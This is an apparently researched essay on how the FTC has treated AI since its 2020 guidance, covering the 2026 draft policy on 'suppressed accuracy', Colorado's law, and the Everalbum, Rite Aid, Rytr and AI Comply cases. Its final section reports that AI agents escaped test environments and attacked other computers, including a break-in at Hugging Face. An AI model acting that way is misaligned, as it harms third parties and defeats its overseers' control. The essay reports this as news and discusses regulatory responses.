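The FTC has since turned its attention to companies that adjust their models to avoid such disparities. In December 2025, Trump ordered it to explain how the FTC Act applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The Commission voted 2-0 to seek comment on a draft policy statement (FTC, 2026). The draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, with comments due by July 31. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

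Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the FTC's view that companies, by selling AI as a tool for solving problems, represent "explicitly and implicitly" that it gives the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers come to rely on this claim, and the FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time.

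The FTC considers it likely to be deceptive for a company to secretly steer its system toward an objective other than the expected one. Ordinary errors, including the false statements known as hallucinations, don't count because the company didn't choose them.

The company's motive makes no difference, so obeying a state law does not excuse deception. From this the FTC draws its most ambitious conclusion, that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the state law requires such deception. The FTC Act contains no clause overriding state law, so the agency relies on an implied conflict between the Act and the state law.

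Companies can avoid the problem by telling users what the system prioritizes. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough if the marketing still suggests that the system aims for the most accurate answer.

The FTC's main example is Colorado. The state's 2024 law would have required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in high-stakes decisions. Companies using AI for these decisions would also have had to write risk policies and assess each system's impact. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the two versions. The new version drops those duties and relies on human review and the notice and correction rights described earlier. It applies the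 state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions and divides liability between developers and users according to fault. A developer isn't liable if a customer discriminates by using the system in a way the developer did not intend.

The FTC acknowledged the revision but said it "poses many of the same concerns," because developers can still be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. The revised law is a much weaker example than the original. It may pressure a developer to change its model, but it doesn't require the developer to hide the change, and the FTC's theory depends on concealment.

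### Objections, and what survives of the 2020 advice

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general urged the FTC not to adopt the statement. They argued that no AI output is neutral, since developers shape it by choosing the data and training methods, and that correcting for bias can make a model more accurate. They added that consumers expect products to comply with the law, and that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate.

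The hospital study supports the guidance on accuracy. Predicting illness instead of cost reduced the racial gap and brought the score closer to what the hospital wanted to know. But the lending example shows that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and reducing disparities, even if it was only a tenth of a point in that case.

The FTC's best answer is that it objects only to concealing the correction. Arnold & Porter expects the agency to say it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. In comments on the draft, Sayyed (2026) agreed that AI is not exempt from Section 5 and that the FTC has long applied deception law to new technology. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* goes further and argues that, despite the talk of ideology, the legal analysis covers only what companies claim about their models.

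On that narrow reading, the proposal is compatible with most of Smith's advice, and nothing in the draft discourages validation or outside testing. Smith also told companies not to deceive people about automated tools. Suppose a vendor tells lenders that model B is the most accurate it can build. The claim is false, because model A predicts defaults slightly better, and it could be deceptive if the difference matters to the lenders. If the vendor instead explains that it left location out of model B to narrow the gap in approvals, it has followed Smith's advice without misleading anyone.

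Smith treated an unjustified disparity as a possible violation that the FTC might pursue, but the current FTC treats a company's effort to remove one as a possible "ideological" objective that the company may have to disclose. Arnold & Porter points out that it isn't clear whether a general notice that a system complies with anti-discrimination law would be enough disclosure. A cautious developer might decide it is safer not to look for model B.

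## What the FTC did about AI after 2020

Smith described existing law, so the FTC could have brought most of its later AI cases without his post. That a case came after the post is weak evidence that the post influenced it. Stronger evidence would be an FTC document that cites the post, or a case that made one of its suggestions a requirement.

### The 2021 post

On April 19, 2021, the FTC published *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI*, a blog post by agency attorney Elisa Jillson. Jillson listed Smith's April 2020 guidance among the FTC's earlier work on algorithms, relied on the same three statutes and drew on the same study of hospital software. *FTC Reiterates AI Best Practices*, by the law firm Hunton, described her post as building on his.

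Jillson added two points. The first was that selling or using a racially biased algorithm can violate Section 5. Smith had tied discrimination to ECOA, which covers only credit, while Section 5 also covers advertising, hiring software and shop security. Her example was a model that uses race, color, religion and sex to find likely buyers for a product, so that some groups never see the offer.

She summed up unfairness as causing "more harm than good." That is looser than the full legal test, which she also gave.

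She also added a warning against exaggerating what AI can do. A developer that promises "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from a model built on data without racial or gender diversity could face an FTC case for deception.

Jillson was also firmer about testing. Smith had told companies to consider whether they should test themselves, but Jillson called it "essential" to test an algorithm for discrimination before using it and periodically afterward. She had no algorithm case to support this. Her example of the FTC enforcing the law on credit discrimination was its action against Bronx Honda, a car dealer accused of misconduct by people rather than by an algorithm.

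### What AMG Capital took away

Three days after Jillson's post, the Supreme Court made it much less expensive for companies to violate Section 5. For decades, the FTC had sued companies in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act to get both an injunction and the money they had taken from consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the justices held unanimously that section 13(b) allows injunctions but not refunds or the surrender of profits.

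Suppose a company earns $10 million from hiring software that it falsely advertises as unbiased. Before the ruling, the FTC could have sued for the $10 million and an order to stop. In the same kind of lawsuit, it can now get only the order. To recover money, it must either show that the company broke a specific rule, or win an administrative case and then prove to a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The second route can take years.

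The ruling left in place the penalties for violating the FCRA, Regulation B or an existing consent order. Smith's advice to lenders and screening companies was therefore still backed by financial penalties, but Jillson's extension to biased algorithms outside credit depended on the statute under which the FTC had just lost its quickest way to obtain money. K&L Gates told clients in *FTC Issues New Guidance Warning That Bias In Artificial Intelligence Could Create Potential Liability* (2021) that the ruling cast doubt on how far the FTC could enforce the new guidance, but that injunctions, legal costs and bad publicity were still reasons to follow it.

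### Orders to delete models

The FTC had already found another way to penalize violations when it settled with Everalbum, the California developer of a photo storage app called Ever, in January 2021. The FTC alleged that Everalbum turned on facial recognition by default in 2017 to group users' photos by the faces in them. From July 2018 to April 2019, the company told users that the feature would stay off unless they activated it. Only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union had that choice, and everyone else couldn't turn it off.

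Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its technology, which it used in services for business customers. It promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely.

The FTC alleged deception under Section 5. Smith, who was still the bureau's director, commented on the settlement in the agency's announcement. The case closely matches his warning about the Facebook setting, and Jillson wrote that Everalbum "reinforces that point." But the misleading statements ended in 2019, before Smith published his guidance, and the FTC had already used the same theory against Facebook. The guidance and the Everalbum case are better seen as two results of the Facebook case than as cause and effect.

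The remedy went beyond anything in the post. Everalbum paid no money, but it had to delete the photos of deactivated users, the facial data of users who hadn't expressly consented, and every facial recognition model developed with users' photos. If it had deleted only the photos, it could have kept selling the technology it had developed with them.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this a "course correction," according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, because commissioners had let companies that broke data protection law keep the resulting algorithms. A 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had also covered algorithms. The Commission finalized the Everalbum settlement by a 4-0 vote.

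In March 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were over 13. Hundreds of users did so and kept their access even after they changed their birth dates to show they were younger. The companies allegedly collected names, email addresses and records of food, activity and weight without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and deleted the data only when a parent asked.

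This was a case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) rule, which requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13. The FTC could obtain a penalty despite *AMG Capital* because the companies had allegedly broken a rule. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the illegally collected data. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* calls it the first COPPA case with that remedy.

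The Kurbo case came after Smith's post, but it followed from COPPA and the Everalbum case. The post doesn't discuss COPPA, and the FTC didn't accuse Kurbo of making a bad automated decision about anyone. Smith's most relevant point is his general advice to be careful about how a company collects data for an algorithm.

### Rite Aid and the duty to test

The Rite Aid case comes much closer to enforcing Smith's advice. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. According to the FTC's (2023) complaint, Rite Aid built a database of at least tens of thousands of people, many of them shown in poor images from security cameras or phones. The system compared each customer's face, captured by store cameras, with the database and produced a confidence score for whether two images showed the same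 person. If the score was high enough, the system alerted an employee.

The alert generally didn't include the score, so an employee couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one. Most entries in the database carried the instruction "Approach and Identify." If employees thought the match was right, they were supposed to ask the person to leave, and call the police if the person refused.

Many of the matches were wrong. In one five-day period, a single entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 of the system's alerts were implausible because it had just matched the same person in a distant city. In one incident, employees called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched to an image they described as "a white lady with blonde hair."

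A simple test before launch would have shown why such a system needs to be extremely accurate. Suppose a store has 1,000 visitors a day, two of whom are in the database. If the system identifies both and wrongly flags just 1% of the others, it produces two correct alerts and about ten false ones. About five out of six alerts are therefore wrong, even though the system classifies 99% of visitors correctly.

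The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never ran such a test or asked its first vendor whether anyone else had. The vendor's contract expressly disclaimed accuracy. An internal presentation that recommended expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance."

Rite Aid also failed to check whether errors varied by race or sex, although alerts in mostly Black or Asian areas, and alerts for women, were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. Rite Aid's choice of which stores got the system made the racial disparity worse. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. By those figures, a store in one of the other areas was roughly six times as likely to have the system as a store in an area where white people were the largest group.

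The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable precautions, including testing, was unfair under Section 5. It separately alleged that the company had violated a 2010 order on data security. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and paid no fine.

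If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of a match, and it must investigate their complaints and reply in writing. These duties resemble the FCRA's notice and dispute rights, which didn't apply because Rite Aid was using its own records. Smith had only suggested that companies using their own records consider offering similar rights.

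The case also made his advice on testing something the FTC would enforce outside lending. Most of the conduct came before April 2020, and Rite Aid stopped using the technology that year, so it would be wrong to say that the company ignored the post. The law firm Perkins Coie listed Jillson's 2021 post and a 2023 FTC policy statement on biometric information among its references on the case, but both appeared after Rite Aid had stopped.

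The commissioners who approved the settlement left before the current FTC began campaigning against adjusting models for fairness. The agency might not bring the racial part of the case today, but five false accusations for every correct one would be a problem regardless of the customers' race.

### False claims about AI

The FTC then shifted its attention from what AI did to people toward what companies said about it. In September 2024 it announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold an automated legal service, and three were against sellers of online business schemes that promised easy income using AI. The fifth, against Rytr, concerned a different issue. The FTC continued to bring similar cases under both Democratic and Republican leadership.

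| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Result or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its service was a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's | $193,000 and notices to past subscribers |
| IntelliVision (2024) | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked evidence for this | Order against unsupported claims |
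| Workado (2025) | Its detector recognized AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy was 53% in a test on general text | Order against unsupported claims and notices to customers |
| Air AI (2025) | Its AI could replace human sales staff and earn buyers large sums | The claims were false or unsupported | Lawsuit |

All four are deception cases. They match Jillson's second addition, since Smith's post doesn't cover how companies advertise their AI. The IntelliVision case closely resembles her hypothetical example, but with facial recognition instead of hiring software. Her post wasn't the legal basis for the cases either, because the FTC had required advertisers to have evidence for their claims long before companies sold AI.

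The FTC enforced little of Smith's technical advice in these cases, and Workado is an example. According to the FTC, the company had trained its detector on academic writing but sold it for text of every kind. Asking how representative the data set was, one of the four questions Smith took from the 2016 report, would have exposed the problem. But the FTC objected to the 98% claim. Workado could probably have sold the same product legally if it had told customers that the detector was reliable only for academic writing.

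Rite Aid, by contrast, had made no promise to shoppers about accuracy, so the FTC had to rely on unfairness. Proving unfairness requires proof of injury and is harder than showing that a number in an advertisement is false.

In the Air AI case, the FTC could seek money for customers despite *AMG Capital* because it alleged violations of its telemarketing and business opportunity rules, not just Section 5. No comparable rule covers a company that exaggerates the accuracy of an ordinary AI product.

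### Rytr and misuse by customers

Smith advised companies that sell AI tools to consider how others could abuse those tools and whether access controls could prevent the abuse. His example was voice cloning, which can help people who have lost their speech but can also help a fraudster imitate someone's relative. The FTC's case against Rytr is the best test of this advice.

Rytr sold a writing assistant whose many functions included generating customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and receive a detailed review with facts the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated very large numbers of reviews. It charged Rytr with unfairness and with giving others the means to deceive, and the 2024 consent order barred the company from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

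The order went further than Smith had suggested. It removed the function altogether, even for people who wanted help describing a product they had bought. An access control of the kind Smith had in mind could have limited the number of reviews per user or required the user to supply the facts.

Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, dissented, joined by Melissa Holyoak. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that the FTC can't prove substantial injury by showing that customers could use a general-purpose tool to deceive people. He also warned that such cases would discourage innovation.

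Ferguson became chair in January 2025, and that December the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the original case had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

Ferguson had the stronger legal argument, at least on the injury. A tool that can write a fake review can also write an honest one, and the harm occurs only when someone posts the fake, whom the FTC can still pursue. Under his position, the FTC could also bring a case against a developer whose tool has little honest use, or one that knows of actual harm and does nothing. But a developer that ignores Smith's advice on misuse is now unlikely to face FTC action until someone is harmed.

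### The deleted posts

In March 2025 the new leadership also took down more than 300 business posts from the Biden years, removing much of the advice the FTC had given since Smith's post. *Wired*, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that the deletions covered four years of business guidance, including consumer protection information about AI and posts on the agency's privacy lawsuits against Amazon and Microsoft. Common Dreams called the removal potentially illegal.

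Smith published his post during Trump's first term, and Jillson's came out during Biden's presidency. Deleting a post does not change any statute, and the FTC brought the Workado case the following month. In practice, the deletion hurts smaller companies, which may have relied on free advice that a large company could get from its lawyers.

The FTC kept bringing AI cases, but on narrower grounds. Proskauer's *Calibrating Biden Era Issues in 2026's 1st Half* describes the Commission as choosing the theories it considers legally sustainable under a more restrained view of its authority. The Workado and Rytr cases fit that description. Both companies sold AI writing products, and the FTC kept the Workado order, which was based on a false claim, but dropped the Rytr order, which was based on what customers might do.

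### AI agents and the 2026 investigation

By the fall of 2026, the FTC was dealing with AI systems that had caused trouble on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and attacked other computers. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

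Ferguson discussed AI agents at a Reuters event on September 25. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he said that it was too early for new laws, that the FTC would enforce existing ones, and that companies shouldn't use humanlike descriptions of their agents to avoid responsibility. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

This is close to Smith's central claim that existing duties still apply when companies use new technology. It is also consistent with the Rytr dissent, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with its reviews, whereas a company that runs its own agent has no customer to blame.

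Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan concludes that this creates a de facto federal standard requiring companies to keep detailed logs of who authorized each task and what the agent had permission to do. Such logs would help a company defend itself, but a chair's remark at a conference is even further from a legal requirement than Smith's blog post was.

Five days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior.

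On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations and make top executives testify. Curi's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, though CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also reported the subpoenas.

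Little in Smith's post applies to these incidents, because it mostly covers decisions such as whether someone gets a loan, not agents breaking into another company's servers. His advice on accountability and access controls is the most relevant, but he was worried about outsiders misusing a tool, not about its owner losing control of it.

To bring an unfairness case, the FTC would also need evidence that the incidents substantially injured consumers, and a break-in at Hugging Face harms another business first. Deception may be easier to prove. If a company told customers that it kept its agents under control while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could compare the company's claims with its conduct, as it did with Everalbum's promises about facial recognition. That may be why it asked for marketing materials as well as incident reports. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group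 of state attorneys general took a similar approach and sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.
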